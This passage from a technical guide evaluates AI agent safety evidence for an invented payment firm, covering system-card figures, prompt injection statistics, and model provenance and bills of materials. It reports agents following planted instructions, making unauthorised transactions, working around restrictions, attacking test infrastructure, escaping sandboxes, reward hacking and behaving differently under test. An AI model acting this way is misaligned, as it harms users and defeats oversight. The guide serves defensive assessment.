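The closest published test of robustness to messages from other agents is in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). OpenAI gave a browsing agent access to a simulated message board that contained planted instructions, such as requests to disclose private information. The older GPT-5.6 Sol followed the instructions in 52% of runs. Astra engaged with the board in 27% of runs but never followed the instructions.

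Tests of harmful tool use cover requests from the agent's own user. An employee might ask the payment agent to pay a friend's company for goods that never arrived. Haiku 5.5 refused 84.3% of malicious requests in coding tests and about 82.6% in computer-use tests. A model that resists prompt injection well can still do badly on these tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports in its summary that the model refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models compared, yet matched or beat Claude Opus 5 on every prompt injection test. Anthropic also warns that Opus 5.5 is more likely than previous models to follow some malicious instructions.

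An agent can leak data even when nobody attacks it. OpenAI tested Astra on tasks in realistic email, messaging and sales software, with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking files and complicated permissions. Astra's rate of unauthorised transactions was 6.8%, and its rate of improper data disclosure was 4.3%. When OpenAI gave the model a confirmation policy, which tells it when to ask the user before acting, unauthorised transactions fell to 4.3%, but improper disclosure stayed about the same, at 4.5%.

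Builders also need to know whether an agent stays within its authorised scope when something blocks its way. If `propose_payment` rejects an invoice for €12,000 because of its €10,000 cap, the agent should report the problem rather than draft two payments of €6,000, even if the firm owes the money. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes far more serious failures, in which Claude models reached the internet during evaluations and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations.

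OpenAI has since tested for this with a honeypot, a tempting target that the model should leave alone. It set extremely hard hacking problems and hid a second copy of the answer in the surrounding test equipment. According to the card of 3 September 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the equipment in 55.4% of runs and Astra in none. A clean result for one version is weak evidence about the next. Later that month Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

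### Figures from recent system cards

Most of the figures in the table come from developers' system cards. Two appear in Schneier's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) gives the most recent figures, from November. The figure for Google's Gemini 4 Argon comes from Gray Swan's public tracker, as reported in UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*. "Not stated" means that the source in that row doesn't give the information. If that source is a press report, the developer's system card may include it.

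| Model | Source | What counted as a failure | Failure rate | Attempts | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | Following hidden instructions from OpenAI's automated attacker | 0.21% | 1 | Not stated |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | Following hidden instructions from Gray Swan's set of 1,810 attacks | 8.5% | 15 | On |
| Claude Opus 5 | Schneier | Following hidden instructions from a Gray Swan set | 0.2%; 2.0% | 1; 15 | Not stated |
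| Claude Opus 5 | The Decoder | Following hidden instructions while browsing, in 129 scenarios | 0% | Not stated | Anthropic's own software |
| Gemini 4 Argon | UA.News | Following hidden instructions in Gray Swan's tracker | 2.3% | 15 | Not stated |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Help Net Security | Not refusing a user's malicious coding request | 15.7% | Not stated | Off in most tests |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | Making an unauthorised transaction in office software | 6.8%; 4.3% | No attacker | Without; with a confirmation policy |
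| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | Working around a warning or access restriction | 19% | No attacker | Off |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Help Net Security | Using credentials or files outside a weakened sandbox | 3.3% | No attacker | Sandbox weakened on purpose |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Help Net Security | The same | 3.1% | No attacker | Sandbox weakened on purpose |

Readers can't use this table to rank the models. Refusing to write malware and ignoring a hidden instruction are different abilities, and a sandbox that Anthropic deliberately weakened allows failures that a sound one would prevent.

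Even the three 15-attempt rows are not comparable, although they all use Gray Swan's attacks. Anthropic reports a rate of 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, while OpenAI reports 27.0%. That seven-point gap for one model is far larger than the 0.3-point gap between Opus 5 and Argon. TechFeed reports that Anthropic used 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios, while OpenAI used 1,810 attacks. The model's settings may also have differed.

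Astra's rate of 8.5% is further from the other two. If the two tests differed for Astra by the same ratio as for Sol, its rate in Anthropic's version would be about 6%, still three times that of Opus 5. This suggests that Opus 5 really was harder to hijack than Astra, but the estimate is valid only if the additional attacks affect both OpenAI models equally.

Comparisons within one test are more reliable, provided the conditions match. OpenAI compares Astra's 8.5% with Sol's 27.0% and says that Astra's safeguards were on, but does not say whether Sol's were. If Sol's were off, some of the improvement is due to the safeguards.

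Safeguards can account for nearly all of a good result. VentureBeat reports that in a browser test of Claude Opus 4.8, 31.5% of attack attempts succeeded without safeguards and 0.5% succeeded with them. A builder that uses only the model should find out which of the tested safeguards come with it. The payment firm runs its own harness, so a result from Anthropic's browser software may reflect protections that the firm doesn't have.

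### One attempt and a hundred

A fraudster who fails with one invoice can send another. If every attempt has the same chance *p* of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

With *p* = 1% and *n* = 100, this is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

But attempts may not be independent. Suppose an attack always succeeds against a model in 1% of scenarios, perhaps those with a particular invoice layout, and always fails in the other 99%. A single attempt in a random scenario still has a 1% chance of success. If the attacker tries 100 times in that scenario, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is also 1%, because every attempt has the same result. Two models with the same single-attempt success rate can therefore have very different resistance to a persistent attacker.

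Measured results fall between the two cases. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that a single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time in Gray Swan's test of Claude Opus 4.5, an older model.

| Attempts | If attempts were independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| 100 | 99% | 63% |

The formula works fairly well for 10 attempts but badly for 100, because by then the attacker has already succeeded in the weak scenarios and the remaining ones are much harder. Opus 5 shows a milder form of the same effect. Its 0.2% rate for one attempt would give about 3% for 15 attempts if they were independent, but Anthropic measured 2.0%. A builder who expects 100 attempts needs a test with 100 attempts, because the success rate can't be calculated from the rates for one or 15.

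An "attack success rate" may also not show how many attempts the attacker had. In an early test of its browser agent, Anthropic gave an attacker 100 attempts in each environment but calculated the rate as a percentage of all attacks. The result for Opus 4.5 was 1%, which PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes as a meaningful risk. With 100 environments, for example, there would be 10,000 attacks, and a 1% rate would mean 100 successes. These could all be in one environment or spread across all 100, so the attacker could have eventually succeeded in anywhere from 1% to 100% of environments. Anthropic's later cards also report the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded, which is the figure to look for if the attacker can keep trying.

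The firm can partly control the number of attempts. For example, its harness can hold back further emails from a sender after the first suspicious one. A fraudster with many email addresses would get around that rule, but each attempt would take more work.

### When no attack succeeds

How much a 0% failure rate tells you depends heavily on the number of trials. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The value of *p* at which this chance drops to 5% is called the 95% upper bound, and is conventionally treated as the highest rate consistent with the data. For 300 trials without a failure, (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 1%. For any reasonably large test without failures, the bound is approximately 3 divided by the number of trials.

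For the 129 browser scenarios in which nobody hijacked Opus 5, the upper bound on the hijacking rate is about 2.3%. A tester would need about 3,000 independent scenarios with no successful hijack to show by the same method that the rate is below 0.1%.

Repeated runs of the same test are not independent trials. Suppose the firm hides instructions in ten invoices, runs each invoice 30 times, and no attack succeeds. If success depends mostly on the invoice, the evidence from these 300 runs is closer to that from ten trials, for which the upper bound on the success rate is 26%. The firm would learn more by running 300 different invoices once each.

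The bound also covers only attacks like those in the test. It allows for bad luck in drawing the sample, but not for kinds of attack that nobody tried. OpenAI likewise cautions that zero attacks in its honeypot test, which used two planted targets in one kind of hacking challenge, don't establish that Astra would respect every boundary elsewhere.

Small counts above zero are uncertain too. The 3% in the logistics company's invented agent card comes from 6 false confirmations in 200 tests, and its 95% interval runs from about 1% to 6%. If version 2.3 then produced 3 false confirmations in another 200 tests, the company could not confidently claim an improvement.

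### Attackers who adapt

A static test uses a fixed list of attacks, so a developer can easily repeat it to compare versions. In an adaptive test, attackers watch how the system responds and change their approach, as a real attacker would. Academic researchers have repeatedly tested defences that stopped almost every attack on a fixed list, and broken them most of the time once they could adapt their attacks. A low attack success rate in a static test is therefore best read as a minimum for how often a real attacker would succeed.

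Static lists also go out of date. TechFeed reports that Anthropic replaced an earlier Gray Swan benchmark because Claude models had nearly reached a perfect score. OpenAI dropped two injection tests for the same reason. One covered connectors, which link a model to outside services. According to VentureBeat, it was the only injection test in OpenAI's April 2026 card for GPT-5.5. A buyer who relied on that card had a score only for known attacks on one channel.

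The choice of attacks can make a new model look more robust than it is. OpenAI tested Astra against a fixed set of jailbreaks, prompts that try to make a model give help it should refuse. Attacker models had written them specifically to defeat earlier GPT models, so those models were bound to do worse, as OpenAI acknowledges. To make the test fairer, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker model that was not used in Astra's training.

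A separate test used attackers that could read Astra's answers and change their strategy over several messages. The model passed only if it gave no unsafe help in any of *n* attacks. This demanding standard is a good one for security because an attacker needs to succeed only once. OpenAI reports an improvement over earlier models on this test too.

Astra's injection results show why the source of the attacks matters. OpenAI both trains the model and tests it internally with an automated attacker called GPT-Red. In the internal tests, Astra resisted 99.79% of hidden instructions, up from 96.23%, apparently for GPT-5.6 Sol, which is an 18-fold drop in successful attacks. On Gray Swan's attacks, the success rate fell only about threefold, from 27.0% to 8.5%. The number of attempts explains a little of the difference, but even over 15 independent attempts, OpenAI's internal figures would imply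 a 14-fold drop. Most likely, Astra learned to resist GPT-Red's style of attack particularly well. Fraudsters won't be using GPT-Red, so Gray Swan's result is the better guide for the payment firm.

Gray Swan's attacks are a fixed collection from competitions held earlier in 2026, and nobody wrote them for Astra or for an invoice agent. How far a fraudster can adapt depends partly on feedback, so if the payment agent never replies to strangers, a fraudster learns little from a failed invoice. But anyone can pay for access to the same hosted model, imitate the firm's setup and practise until an attack works.

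### Tests that the model recognises

A test is less useful if the model recognises it and behaves differently as a result. Help Net Security reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 and its more restricted version, Fable 5.2, expressed suspicion that they were being tested more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes the two models' behaviour in real use harder to predict.

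Anthropic also examined the model's internal activity during its automated behavioural audit. In 43% of Mythos 5.2 transcripts and 36% of Opus 5.5 transcripts, the investigators linked awareness of being tested to a particular choice the model made. In a LessWrong post, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the card gives little indication of which way that awareness changed behaviour, or by how much. The objection is fair, since a model that thinks it is being tested might be more careful, or might take more liberties because it expects no real consequences. The 43% comes from an audit of general behaviour, though, and the share in prompt injection tests could be quite different.

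To measure the effect, a tester could run each attack in two versions, one with obviously artificial names and addresses and one with realistic material, and report both failure rates. OpenAI takes a related approach, replaying more than 54,000 real internal coding tasks with Astra in place of the model that originally did them. On a matched set, Astra received about 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol. The payment firm could do the same on a small scale by replaying last quarter's emails and invoices, with hidden instructions added to some of them and the agent connected to a copy of the accounts.

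### Results with somebody else's tools

Model developers test with their own tools and instructions, which differ from those in a builder's agent. OpenAI's confirmation policy cut GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of unauthorised transactions from 38.0% to 7.4%. The 38.0% rate is the relevant one for a firm that builds its own harness without such a policy.

Settings that seem unrelated to security can also affect the results. In the browser test of Opus 4.8 with safeguards on, the attack success rate was 0.5% when the model reasoned at length before acting and zero when it didn't. A builder who turns on extended reasoning to improve accuracy may not notice that a different row of the table now applies.

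It is hard to predict whether a change of tools will raise or lower a robustness result. A model that resists hidden instructions in web pages may be more likely to follow them in a reply from an accounting tool, because such replies were usually genuine in training. But `propose_payment` accepts only three arguments and pays only suppliers on file, so many instructions that would succeed in a browser have no effect there. The developer's result helps the firm choose between models, but the firm has to test the payment agent to learn how it behaves.

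### The minimum record for a result

A rate is usable only if the reader can tell what it measured. The table lists the minimum that a developer, an outside tester or the firm itself should record. The entries are invented and describe a test of the payment agent.

| Field | Example entry | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The exact version of the hosted model, the test date and the reasoning setting | The reader may apply the result to a later version |
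| Tools | Email and PDF readers; version 1 of `propose_payment`; the firm's standing instructions | The reader can't tell whether the agent resembles their own |
| Safeguards | The developer's injection filter was on; no clerk reviewed the drafts | A good filter looks like a good model |
| Attack source | Outside testers wrote the attacks for this agent and revised them between attempts | A score against old, known attacks looks like general resistance |
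| Attempts | Ten for each invoice, even after a success | A single-attempt rate looks like protection from a persistent attacker |
| Success criterion | The agent drafted a payment with the wrong supplier or amount | One tester counts drafts and another counts only completed payments |
| Sample size | 150 invoices and 1,500 attempts; testers repeated 12 runs that had crashed | Nobody can judge how much luck was involved |
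| Result and interval | 6 of 150 invoices (4%), with a 95% interval of 1.5% to 8.5%; 15 of 1,500 attempts (1%) | Chance differences look like real ones |
| Tester | A security company that the firm paid, with the right to publish | The reader can't allow for the tester's interests |

The interval applies to invoices, because ten attempts with the same invoice are not independent. A supplier that reports only the 1% makes the same test result look much better.

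### Keeping the runs behind a score

Crashed runs, which belong in the sample-size row, are easy to leave out. *Rollout Cards* (Masters, Liu and Albrecht, May 2026) audited 50 popular code repositories for training and evaluating agents. None reported the number of failed, crashed or skipped runs alongside the headline score. Most dropped these runs without showing a count, and some included them in the score without any indication.

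Suppose a tester makes 400 runs, of which 100 crash, and the attack succeeds in 12. The attack success rate is 3% if the tester counts the crashes as successful defences and 4% if the tester leaves them out. If some agents crashed after drafting a fraudulent payment, both figures are too low.

A rollout is the record of one run, including what the agent saw, each action it took, what came back and how the run ended. Masters and colleagues propose publishing these records in a "rollout card", along with the rule used to calculate a score from them and a list of what that rule left out. Anyone can apply a different rule to the same runs. For hosted models, this may be the only way to recheck a result, since the developer may have withdrawn the tested version by the time somebody questions the result.

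Masters and colleagues rescored results that other researchers had published. Changing only the scoring rule moved scores by up to 20.9 percentage points and in one case reversed the order of two leading models. In GAP, a set of tool-safety tests, 20.6% of the responses that the original scoring had certified as safe came with a forbidden tool call. For an agent builder, this is the paper's most worrying finding. A payment agent could write "I can't approve this change of supplier" and draft the payment anyway, and a scorer that reads only the final message would count that as a successful defence.

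Rollout cards can follow the same tiers of disclosure as model cards, because a rollout card can omit or restrict the attack texts as long as it lists what is missing and why. The card only records what the testers did, so it doesn't make up for a test that used weak attacks.

### Who ran the test

Developers can test a model before release, with safeguards on or off, and inspect its internals while it runs. They also decide which results to publish. The recent cards include unflattering results, such as Opus 5.5's low refusal rate and the 19% of runs in which Astra worked around a restriction, but a buyer can't tell how many tests a developer left out.

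Third parties have less access but can run the same test on many companies' models. Gray Swan funds its public tracker itself and keeps control of the conclusions, according to UA.News. It also works with the companies it grades, and developed 12 new tests with Nvidia. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL still had the worst injection result, with a 94.3% chance of compromise across 15 attacks. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* puts Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro at 64.7%. Both are open-weight models, which a small builder is likely to run without a developer's safeguards. Rankings depend on the test. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best on reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task, while Google's two Gemini 4 models did best on injection.

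Outside testers don't always get the model that customers will use. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined Mythos 5.2 before release. The blogger thezvi notes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that METR received an early version that was stronger at AI research than the released one. He also infers from the report that METR could run rather few tests. The version row of the minimum record matters as much for an outside report as for a developer's own.

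Government institutes have no product to sell, and developers may give them access to models before release. The UK AI Security Institute tested the model behind Mythos 5.2. TechFeed reports that the institute and its US counterpart, CAISI, also helped Gray Swan and Anthropic develop the injection benchmark in Anthropic's card. Their involvement makes the benchmark more credible, although one of the companies it tests helped design it. Like the risk assessments under California's SB 53, government tests tend to focus on severe dangers, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, rather than less severe ones, such as invoice fraud.

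Announcements often name the testers without giving their findings. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names the evaluators METR and Frontier Design in one sentence and refers readers to the system card for details. A builder should look there for what the testers tried and found, since a tester's name shows only that someone outside the company had access.

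## Hashes, signatures and bills of materials

METR tested an early version of Mythos 5.2 that differed from the one customers received. Any document in the payment firm's files can have the same mismatch, and a model card or test result helps only if it describes the version the firm uses. The firm can check the version of files on its own machines with hashes and signatures. For the hosted model, it has to rely on its own tests and the developer's version names. An inventory records which version each document describes.

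### A hash identifies a file

A hash is a short fingerprint that a standard calculation derives from a file's contents. SHA-256, a common choice, turns a file of any size into 64 characters. Changing one weight in the classifier produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to build a second file with the same one. The check has three steps:

1. The uploader calculates the hash of the weights file and publishes it, along with the name of the algorithm.
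2. The firm downloads the file and runs the same calculation.
3. If the two hashes match, the firm has exactly the file that the uploader measured.

The harness can repeat the calculation each time it loads the classifier and reject a file that someone has swapped on the firm's own server.

A matching hash does not show who made the file or whether it contains a backdoor. If the hash is on the same page as the file, an attacker who takes over the uploader's account can replace both.

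The payment firm also runs another user's 8-bit copy of the classifier. Quantisation changes the stored numbers, so this copy cannot match the original uploader's hash. The firm could instead download the original, check its hash and do the quantisation itself. It would then have a hash for each file and know how the second was made from the first.

### A signature ties the file to a publisher

A publisher signs a file with a private key, which it keeps secret, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes the Open Source Security Foundation's signature format for models. The signing program hashes every file in the model's folder, lists the hashes and signs the list. It stores the signature in a separate file, so the model doesn't change.

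Signing the whole folder is useful because files other than the weights affect how a model behaves. The classifier's configuration might specify that output 0 means "invoice" and output 1 means "advertisement". If someone swapped the two labels, the hash of the weights would still match, but the signature check would fail.

The firm has to know whose signature to expect. With Sigstore, a public signing service, a publisher can sign through an account with an identity provider instead of managing a long-term key. The person checking the model then enters the expected account and provider, as Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* shows. Sigstore also keeps a public log of signatures, where publishers can look for any they did not make. The OMS format also accepts bare keys and self-signed certificates, but the firm then has to find out separately who owns the key.

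As with A2A Agent Cards, a valid signature doesn't show that the contents are safe. The signer could be someone who stole the signing key, or an honest publisher who doesn't know that somebody poisoned the training data. An old release also keeps its valid signature after researchers find a flaw in it, so the firm has to check the version as well.

### A signed record of training

A signature on the finished model doesn't show how the publisher made it. Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues (2026), in *AIBoMGen*, present a training platform that acts as an outside observer and produces signed evidence:

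1. The developer uploads a dataset, a base model and the training settings, but cannot run its own code on the platform.
2. The platform trains the model in an isolated environment.
3. It hashes the inputs and outputs, including the dataset, the base model and the trained model, and signs a record that links them.
4. It adds details of the software environment, puts everything into a machine-readable inventory and signs that too.

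With such a record, the payment firm could check that the 5,000 documents the uploader shows it are the ones used in training. The documents don't have to be public. *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (2026) notes that including raw data in an inventory is often neither feasible nor desirable, and recommends identifiers and cryptographic links instead. An auditor who later gets access to the data can compare its hashes with those in the record.

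Producing the inventory took about 0.4 seconds, whether training took 13 seconds or nearly four minutes. These were small jobs on one computer, and larger files take longer to hash.

The platform is a proof of concept that supports only TensorFlow and only tables and images, so it could not have trained a language-model classifier. Poisoned data in a valid format passes its checks, and anyone who stole the platform's signing key could forge records. The security evaluation covers possible attacks and countermeasures but does not measure how many attacks the platform stops.

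Forbidding developers to run their own code is also a serious restriction. Other projects allow more freedom by training inside protected hardware. Vandendriessche and colleagues object that this adds cost, ties users to particular suppliers and relies on hardware with a history of leaks.

### Hosted models have a name but no file

The firm never receives the hosted model's weights, so it cannot hash them and can identify the model only by the name it puts in each request. In a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, Sharif claims that no production system signs each output in a way that ties it to a model version. The draft proposes a remedy, but it is one person's proposal, not a standard. Even with signed outputs, the firm would depend on the developer to sign truthfully.

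For now, the version name is the main evidence, and names can be misleading. These examples come from the documentation of Anthropic and OpenAI's *Changelog*:

| Name in the request | What it refers to |
|---|---|
| `claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929` | One dated version |
| `claude-sonnet-4-5` | An alias for the most recent dated version of Sonnet 4.5 |
| `claude-sonnet-4-6` | One fixed version, although the name has no date |
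| `chat-latest` | The latest model for paying ChatGPT users, which OpenAI regularly replaces |

The second and third names look alike but work differently, because Anthropic changed its naming with the 4.6 generation. A builder who guesses from the format could mistake a moving alias for a fixed version. OpenAI moved `chat-latest` to a new version on 24 November 2026 and recommends its GPT-6.2 models for production instead.

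The firm should use a fixed name, although this only postpones the change until the developer retires the model. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* promises at least 60 days' notice before publicly released models are retired. Requests to a retired model fail with an error. Customers who rent the model through a cloud platform may have different dates and shouldn't rely on an email. OpenAI notifies affected customers by email and in its documentation. OpenAI's *Deprecations* records six months' notice for `chatgpt-image-latest`, so even a name that ends in "latest" can stop working.

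Some harnesses automatically switch to another model when a request fails. The payment firm should turn this off unless it has tested the substitute, because an error is safer than a silent replacement.

### Regression tests as a partial substitute

Developers and builders may disagree about which changes are significant. According to *Backward compatibility*, an older copy of OpenAI's API reference, a new model version can respond differently to the same prompt, and this is not considered a breaking change. The page advises builders to use fixed versions and write their own tests.

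A regression test runs a saved set of tasks again after a change and compares the results. The payment firm could save 200 invoices, some with hidden instructions, and record the correct supplier and amount for each. It would run the test before moving to a new version, and perhaps once a week on the current one in case the model changes but keeps the same name.

The size of the set determines which changes the firm can detect. Suppose a new version mishandles 2% of invoices that the old one handled correctly. The formula for repeated attempts gives a 45% chance that a random set of 30 invoices contains at least one of these, rising to 87% for 100 invoices and 98% for 200.

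Models can also answer the same question differently from one run to the next, so the firm needs to run the old version several times for comparison. If the old version made between 2 and 4 errors in each run of 200 invoices, 5 errors from the new version would be weak evidence that it is worse, but 15 should stop the switch. A single payment drafted to a fraudster's account should also stop it, whatever the average number of errors.

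These tests cover only what the firm thought to include, and they can't prove that the same model is running. To detect smaller changes, the firm could use the first-token comparison from parentage tests.

### Machine-readable inventories

CycloneDX and SPDX, the two widely used formats for bills of materials, both now cover AI. A CycloneDX file can list a model as a component with its model card attached, and each dataset as a separate component. SPDX 3.0 has fields for AI-specific metadata. Sharif criticises both formats for recording lineage without cryptographic verification. Neither format verifies anything by itself, but a CycloneDX file can hold hashes and a signature, as AIBoMGen's records do.

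The reliability of a bill of materials depends on how its author obtained the entries. Vandendriessche and colleagues describe ALOHA, a tool that builds a model's inventory from information on Hugging Face after the model is uploaded. If the uploader omitted the base model or named the wrong one, ALOHA can't detect the error because it didn't monitor the training.

The elements that the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group published in May 2026 fall into seven groups:

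- the inventory itself;
- the system as a whole;
- its models;
- its datasets;
- the infrastructure;
- security controls, such as defences against prompt injection;
- performance and security metrics.

The G7 guide calls for a hash of each model, or the entry "unknown" if the inventory's author can't access the file. The group considered a field for the system's autonomy but left it out, partly because countries may deal with it in other ways. An agent that drafts payments for a clerk and one that sends them unsupervised could therefore have very similar inventories.

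The July guide from CISA and its partners has no fields specifically for AI. Under the guide, authors should produce a new inventory for each release and distinguish information they don't know from information they are withholding. For example, a developer that leaves out its own model's hash is withholding it, whereas the payment firm doesn't know it. CISA also acknowledges that hosted software changes so often that sending an inventory each time could overwhelm both sender and recipient. Neither guide is binding, but the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers of products with digital elements to include a software inventory in their technical documentation.

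Researchers have proposed inventories for agents as well. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) proposes one that lists the system prompt, the initial contents of memory and each MCP server, but only as a concept. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) covers skills, which are packages that add abilities to an agent. Its inventory lists each skill's hash, permissions, dependencies and known vulnerabilities.

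### AgentRiskBOM and its evaluation

*AgentRiskBOM* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) proposes the fullest of these formats. The format links to existing inventories of software and models and adds a record of what the agent may do. Its fields cover tools and their permissions, memory, credentials, autonomy, points where a person must approve an action, delegation to other agents, and logs. A builder can record a hash of the agent's instructions without revealing the text.

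| Inventory | Main contents | Where the entries come from |
|---|---|---|
| CycloneDX or SPDX | Software, models and datasets | Whoever writes the file |
| AIBoMGen | Inputs, settings and outputs of one training run | A platform that carries out the training |
| AgentRiskBOM | An agent's tools, permissions, memory and approval points | Whoever describes the agent |

Dutta and Moharir filled in the format for 13 open-source agents, including AutoGPT and OpenHands, and all 13 files passed the automatic format check. They then compared AgentRiskBOM with older kinds of inventory on 16 capabilities they had defined themselves. AgentRiskBOM scored 14, software inventories scored 1, and two kinds of AI inventory scored 1.5 and 2. The older inventories scored zero on 13 of the capabilities, including memory, approval points and communication between agents, although the G7's fields partly cover the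 last of these.

The AgentRiskBOM paper also used 52 risk scenarios in 14 categories to test whether a reviewer could notice each risk from an inventory's fields. AgentRiskBOM had the necessary fields for all applicable categories, compared with 20.9% for an AI inventory and 10.5% for a software inventory. The test measured whether the fields exist, not whether reviewers would notice the risks in practice, and it involved no live attacks.

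To test whether the format exposes changes, Dutta and Moharir made 33 random alterations to the agents' files, such as adding a tool, disabling a log or removing an approval step. Their software found and correctly classified all 33. This was an easy test, because every alteration was to a field that the software compares. If someone gives an agent a new tool without updating its file, the software does not detect the change.

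The risk scores are rougher. Two scoring formulas ranked the agents in a similar order (correlation 0.73) but gave the same label, such as "Moderate" or "High", to only 6 of the 13 agents (46%). Dutta and Moharir recommend using the scores to decide what to review first, not for certification.

### An inventory for the payment agent

The payment firm can start with a table like this one. The entries are invented, and each hash is cut to four characters.

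| Component | Version that runs | Hash | Document on file | Version it describes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | 4.2, by its fixed name | Unknown | System card | 4.2 |
| Classifier | 1.0, 8-bit copy | `7c1e` | Model card | 1.0, original (`e04b`) |
| Accounting tool | `propose_payment`, version 1 | `b20d`, schema only | Publisher's disclosures | 1 |
| Logistics company's agent | 2.3 | `51fa`, A2A Agent Card only | Agent card for people | 2.3, with test results for 2.2 |
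| Firm's instructions | Revision 14 | `98a3` | Approval by the finance director | 14 |
| Whole agent | All of the above | None | Prompt injection test | All of the above |

A short program can find outdated documents by comparing the second column with the last. Here it would flag the classifier's card, which describes a different file, and the logistics company's test results. The firm should also save a hash of each document, because a supplier can rewrite a web page without changing its version number.

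Following AgentRiskBOM, the firm would add that the agent is allowed to read supplier records and create drafts, that it keeps notes on suppliers, and that a clerk approves every draft. If a manager later waived approval for drafts under €500, the versions and hashes of the suppliers' parts would stay the same, so only the approval entry would show the change.

Now suppose the developer announces that it will retire version 4.2 of the hosted model in 60 days and suggests 4.3. The firm would:

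1. search the inventory for every agent that uses 4.2;
2. mark the system card and the injection test as outdated, while the documents on the other components stay current;
3. get the system card for 4.3 and check whether the intended uses, safeguards or injection results differ;
4. run the regression and injection tests with 4.3 on a copy of the accounts;
5. if the results are good enough, switch the name and save a new version of the inventory.

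If the firm rewrites its instructions to fix a failure, the new version becomes revision 15 and the firm has to repeat the tests. It should keep the old inventory so that it can look up which model proposed a payment if someone questions the payment a year later.

If the classifier's hash no longer matches and nobody planned an update, the harness should stop using the file until someone finds out why.

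### Does an inventory make an agent safer?

An inventory can be complete, accurate and signed even if every component in it is dangerous. The G7 group concedes that an inventory "by itself is not sufficient" and wants organisations to connect it to vulnerability scanners and security advisories. CISA notes that even a signed inventory needs separate checks for accuracy and completeness.

Inventories help most with flaws in particular components, such as a malicious release of an MCP server, because a firm can find the affected agents in minutes. A component's absence from the inventory rules out a problem only if the inventory is complete. Inventories help much less with prompt injection, since practically every language model is vulnerable to some extent, so a search by name would return them all.

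The objection is strongest where keeping an inventory displaces testing. Vandendriessche and colleagues cite the manual effort as a major barrier to adoption. But the payment firm's inventory has six rows, and its injection test would be hard to interpret without them. If the test found wrong payments on 4% of invoices, the firm could apply that figure to today's agent only if it knew that the model, the tool and the instructions had not changed since the test.

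## Using the documents in a risk assessment

The payment firm's inventory shows which document describes which version of each part, but the firm still has to decide what its agent may do. It is considering version 2 of `propose_payment`, which would save a clerk some work. However, this version could send money to a fraudster's account as easily as to a supplier's second account.

### The procedure

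1. Map the workflow, from every source of text the agent reads to every action it can take.
2. List the threats, each as a path from an input to a loss.
3. Match each threat to the supplier's disclosure that bears on it.
4. Grade that evidence by who produced it and how well it fits the version and tools in use.
5. Ask the supplier for whatever is missing, and set a deadline.
6. Test the agent on a copy of the real systems.
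7. Choose safeguards, starting with limits that hold whatever the model does.
8. Decide whether to run the agent and with which permissions, and name the person who accepts the remaining risk.
9. Write down the events that will reopen the decision.

The firm should map its workflow before it reads any supplier's documents. A reviewer who starts with the system card will tend to assess the risks that the developer chose to test, and the developer chose them without seeing the firm's invoices.

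### From the workflow to the documents

OpenAI suggests three measures for comparing agents. The reachable surface is everything an agent can access, do or contact. The effective blast radius is the harm that is still possible with the controls in place. The maximum completed effect is the worst outcome the agent can produce before someone else has to make a decision.

For the payment agent, the maximum completed effect includes disclosing a supplier's prices as well as drafting a payment. A clerk approves every payment, but no clerk reads the queries the agent sends to the logistics company's agent, and a manipulated agent could put the prices into a query. OpenAI similarly notes that when an agent drafts replies to customers, approving the outgoing message does not undo the agent's reading of a sensitive record or stop it from disclosing the record another way.

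The table adapts OpenAI's list of common attacks and failures to the payment agent, and adds the supplier's disclosure that bears on each.

| Threat | Disclosure to look for | What the firm can check or limit itself |
|---|---|---|
| An invoice contains hidden instructions | Injection results for documents, in the system card; any "not tested" entry in the model card | Hide instructions in its own old invoices |
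| The agent uses permitted tools for something nobody authorised | The tool's side effects and limits; the model's results on staying within its authorised scope | Block an action on a copy of the accounts and see what the agent tries next |
| A publisher changes or poisons a tool definition | The schema and the policy on notice of changes | Compare each definition with the approved copy |
| The classifier has a backdoor | Lineage record; sources of the fine-tuning data and who could alter them | Compare the weights with the declared parent; never let a label alone approve anything |
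| Somebody swaps a file, or a hosted model changes | Hash or signature; fixed version names; retirement dates | Check the hash at each start; run the regression test |
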